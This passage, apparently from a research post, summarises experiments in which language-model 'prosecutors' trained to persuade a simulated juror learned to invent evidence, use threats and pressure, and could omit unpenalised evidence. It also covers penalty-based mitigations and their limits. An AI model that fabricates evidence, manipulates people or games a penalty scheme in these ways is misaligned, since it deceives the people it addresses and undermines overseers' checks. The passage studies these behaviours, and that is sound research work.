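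With a stubborn juror whose starting belief was 10%, 100 steps of training increased the average rise in the juror's belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller of two prosecutors and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger. Invented evidence also increased, from about one claim per trial to more than six. This isn't Bayesian persuasion, because a Bayesian juror whose 10% was the right starting belief would still average 10% after hearing all the cases, however the prosecutor chose what to reveal. Either this juror was credulous or its starting belief was far too low.

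The prosecutors may have made up some claims unintentionally. Wei and colleagues showed them their own made-up claims and asked whether the claims were true. The prosecutors accepted a given false claim more often as training progressed. Training them to recognize such claims raised their accuracy to nearly 100% but hardly reduced the number of misaligned tactics they used.

Penalties worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each type of misaligned tactic a prosecutor used, and after 200 steps the number of such tactics per trial had fallen by more than half. The prosecutors were less persuasive than those trained without penalties, and the penalties reduced threats and pressure more than distortion. Fine-tuning the prosecutors beforehand on honest examples from a stronger model gave a better balance.

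The list of 11 misaligned tactics includes false information and misrepresentation but not omitting evidence, so a prosecutor that mentioned only the evidence for guilt would incur no penalty. Wei and colleagues didn't measure whether the penalties made the prosecutors omit more evidence.

Neither experiment shows a language model giving calibrated but strategically coarse probabilities. The persuading models in both produced arguments instead of forecasts, and nobody compared stated probabilities with outcomes. Wei and colleagues' prosecutors had little reason to learn coarsening, because inventing evidence worked and carried no penalty. A calibration test would penalize false probabilities but not coarse ones, and neither experiment tested what a model learns under such a penalty.
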